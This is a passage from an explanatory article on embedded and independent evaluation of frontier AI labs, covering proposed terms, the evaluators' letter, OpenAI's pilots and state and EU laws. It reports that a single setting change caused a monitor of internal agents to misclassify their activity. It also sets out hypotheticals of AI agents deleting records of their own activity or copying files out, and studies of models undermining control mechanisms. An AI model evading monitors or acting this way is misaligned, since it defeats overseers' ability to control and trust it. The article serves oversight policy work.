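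*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI and elsewhere, reaches much the same conclusion and uses METR's work at Anthropic as an example. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Even a copy of the system made for outsiders might not have contained it.

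Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made its case, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The evidence from the Hugging Face attack is still strong, since the main model involved was not on public sale. Older kinds of testing are still useful, though. Two virologists with the final version of Fenwick's model and enough time would probably learn more about what a customer could do with it than someone reading Fenwick's monitoring logs.

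An embedded tester's independence also depends largely on the terms the parties agree to. The GovAI researchers divide these terms into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

1. What can evaluators examine? They should look at least at how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned.
2. How do they gather information? They should have access to systems, staff and documents on a par with employees who assess similar risks. If the company refuses a request, it should give its reasons.
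3. How long does the assessment last? It should be continuous, because models and safeguards keep changing.
4. When does it happen? The options run from whenever the developer likes to unannounced visits. A serious incident should prompt a targeted investigation.
5. What terms govern it? The parties should agree in advance on access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection.
6. What does the public learn? Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and say whether any redactions matter to the conclusions.
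7. Who hears about serious concerns? They should go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nothing else works.

The researchers describe weaker options for most of these. A company could host an embedded assessment at a time that suits it, publish nothing, and have no procedure for serious concerns. It could truthfully announce that independent evaluators had worked in its offices, but the public would learn almost nothing from the announcement.

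The researchers, who include Casper, also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and a plan for doing so. That would help with the problem Casper and his colleagues had when they tried to trace what companies had done about outside findings.

### The evaluators' terms and OpenAI's

The AI Evaluator Forum sets out the minimum conditions that it thinks would make embedded evaluation credible. More than 100 people signed its letter in a personal capacity, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had warned in 2024 that red-teaming could become a rubber stamp, and Ben Buchanan, who as Biden's adviser had said the companies were keeping their promise to publish model cards. Some signatories run or work for evaluation groups, whose own contracts these conditions would improve.

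Under the conditions, a developer should not own or govern the organisation that evaluates it. The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings, and keep full editorial control. The developer may request redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

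These conditions are much stricter than the 2023 pledges, but they allow the developer to pick its evaluator and pay it a fee. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors' basic pay came from a central pool. An evaluator that meets every condition in the letter could still want its contract renewed. The request for secure funding is meant to deal with this, but the letter does not say who would provide the money.

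OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September, four days after the letter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles give companies time to fix problems that assessors find before publication and let companies request redactions. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote that access should let assessors challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards.

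Both documents call for several outside organisations with different expertise and allow some details to be kept out of a public report. They also extend the assessment beyond the finished model to how the company trains it and uses it internally. OpenAI invites assessors to check whether its training methods reward deception.

OpenAI and the forum differ over how the outside organisations relate to one another. OpenAI expects different assessors to take different parts of its safety argument, according to their expertise. That is efficient, but if each part has only one assessor, nobody else is in a position to disagree with that assessor's conclusions. The forum wants evaluators to be able to tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

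OpenAI and the forum also differ on how much access testers should have. For testing safeguards, OpenAI proposes what it calls grey box access, which generally means more than a chat window but less than full access to the model's internals. The forum asks for the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. The difference may matter little to a tester trying out jailbreaks but a lot to one investigating why a jailbreak works.

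The harder conflict is over the time to fix problems. Suppose Fenwick's virologists find a way to get weapons advice from its model, and Fenwick has two months to repair the flaw before they can publish. Few people would object, since an early report could help an attacker, and the forum's exceptions for security and public safety would probably allow a delay too. But suppose they find that Fenwick's staff ignored the monitor's warnings for a month, which would not help an attacker if published. With a repair period, Fenwick could change its procedures before the public heard of the failure. If it released a model in the meantime, its customers would not know that the warnings had been ignored.

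Neither delay is unreasonable if it is short and the evaluator can say at once that a serious finding is unresolved. The forum's letter partly provides for this by giving evaluators prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board, but that would help customers only if the board acted.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI put its approach into practice on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. It has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and cooling-off periods, which normally limit where assessors can work afterwards.

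Two of the assessors have described their terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise in which Transluce staff work on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

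Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn when a company has withheld something. This is a modest concession, but it addresses one of the worst features of the contracts Singh and colleagues heard about in 2023, which often barred testers from discussing what they had found.

The right seems to have mattered soon afterwards. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour. An inconclusive result would then partly reflect OpenAI's decisions about access, and would not be grounds for reassurance.

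NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. He thought the claim about the accord was plausible. If so, the accord requires much less than Altman had offered 17 days before it. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots, because the assessors were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

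### Rules with law behind them

The EU's code comes closest to a legal duty to bring in outside testers before a model goes on sale. Under its appendix on external evaluation, companies are to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A developer can decline to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties on evaluating the most capable models.

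The requirement has two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

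The exception for a failed search is sensible because few groups can do this work, but a company could also qualify for it after a half-hearted search. If Fenwick's call offers low pay and a strict confidentiality agreement, good evaluators may not apply, and Fenwick could say that it had tried. It would still have to explain itself to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, whereas the 2023 pledges did not require it to explain itself to anyone.

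California's SB 53 does not require outside testing. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Fenwick could comply by writing that no third party was involved. If it hired its virologists for a week, it would have to disclose how far they were involved, but not who chose them or whether they were free to speak.

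SB 53's exceptions are more transparent than the one in the 2023 pledges. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it has to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under commitment 6 of the pledges, a company could leave out a dangerous result without telling readers it had done so. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invented an outside test would risk a fine.

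*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. The report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. SB 53 already covers internal use to some extent, because developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use.

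Illinois has gone further with a similar law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks. The developer still selects the auditor, who checks whether the developer followed its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully carried out a weak plan. As with the White House accord, the value of the audit depends on what the company promised.

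### Whether access produces evidence

Brundage (2026) argued in January that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Access is the obvious remedy, and much of the debate since then has been about how much companies should give. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title against treating access as evidence, and raises the question of how to ensure that evaluation results are useful.

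In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, the investigators could not query the main model, so they could describe what the agents had done far better than they could test why. Having more investigators working at OpenAI would not have changed that.

Evaluators can get evidence from their access by starting with a claim that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' specific safety claims and having evaluators try to verify or refute them. OpenAI's principles, which use the same idea, define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument made up of such claims, with its assumptions and remaining risks stated.

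For example, Fenwick might claim that its monitor catches at least 95% of attempts by its agents to delete records of their own activity. Embedded evaluators could stage 200 such attempts without warning the staff who run the monitor. If it caught only 150, or 75%, the claim would be false. Another team could repeat the test. Testing a claim this specific leaves a company much less room to judge a worrying result a pass.

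Fenwick still chooses which claims to make. It may make many claims about deleted records and none about agents that copy files to an outside server. Evaluators need time to look for problems that no claim mentions, as Fazelpour and colleagues said of red teams. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

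The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a rushed, badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

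A frontier developer could benefit from a narrow audit in a similar way. After an accident, Fenwick could cite its auditor's approval as proof that it had been careful, even if the audit never covered the part that failed. CDT does not oppose outside assessment, and Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, signed the evaluators' letter. The warning applies most directly to the accord, which calls for an audit without specifying what a good one would include.

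### What strict independence costs

The biggest problem is probably the shortage of people. The GovAI researchers expect that evaluation groups may have to take staff off other research and pre-release model tests. If each of the accord's six signatories hosted three teams the size of Apollo's, evaluators would have to find 108 people with rare skills, many of whom the companies would also want to hire. Every further condition shrinks the pool. For instance, a rule against other significant business with the developer would exclude a consultancy that already helps the developer with security, even if nobody else understands the developer's systems as well.

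The shortage of testers makes the full Gujarat design, with its random assignment, unrealistic for now. But it is a poor reason to go without the rule against pay that depends on findings, since that rule costs a company nothing and excludes hardly anyone worth hiring.

Embedded evaluators pose a security risk because they may overhear conversations or learn working methods that a competitor would value, and employees may tell them more in person than they would in writing. Cooling-off periods reduce the risk. In the United States, for example, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make the job less attractive, because people in the field often move between developers and evaluators.

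But the same researchers point out that on-site work can be safer than remote testing. A remote tester needs credentials that someone could steal, while a company can require an on-site tester to use company computers in a locked room. An evaluator bound by a cooling-off period may even pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. Security is therefore a better argument for controlling how evaluators work than for keeping them out.

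Outside assessment also takes time from engineers, lawyers and managers, and a serious finding can delay a release. Missing a problem can do more damage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that it had temporarily slowed model development and suffered great cost and delays to its research. This suggests that a few weeks of staff time is small by comparison, though it doesn't prove that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack.

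Voluntary assessment also creates a legal risk that falls only on the companies that take part, because evaluators' records could be used against them. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might demand an AI evaluator's notes in the same way. This is a reason to make assessment compulsory for every large developer, which would also leave the most careful companies at less of a disadvantage.

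The GovAI researchers mention another way to reassure nervous companies: an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade more companies to take part. But it would also let a company stop an assessment as soon as the results looked bad, so the public would mostly see assessments that had gone well.
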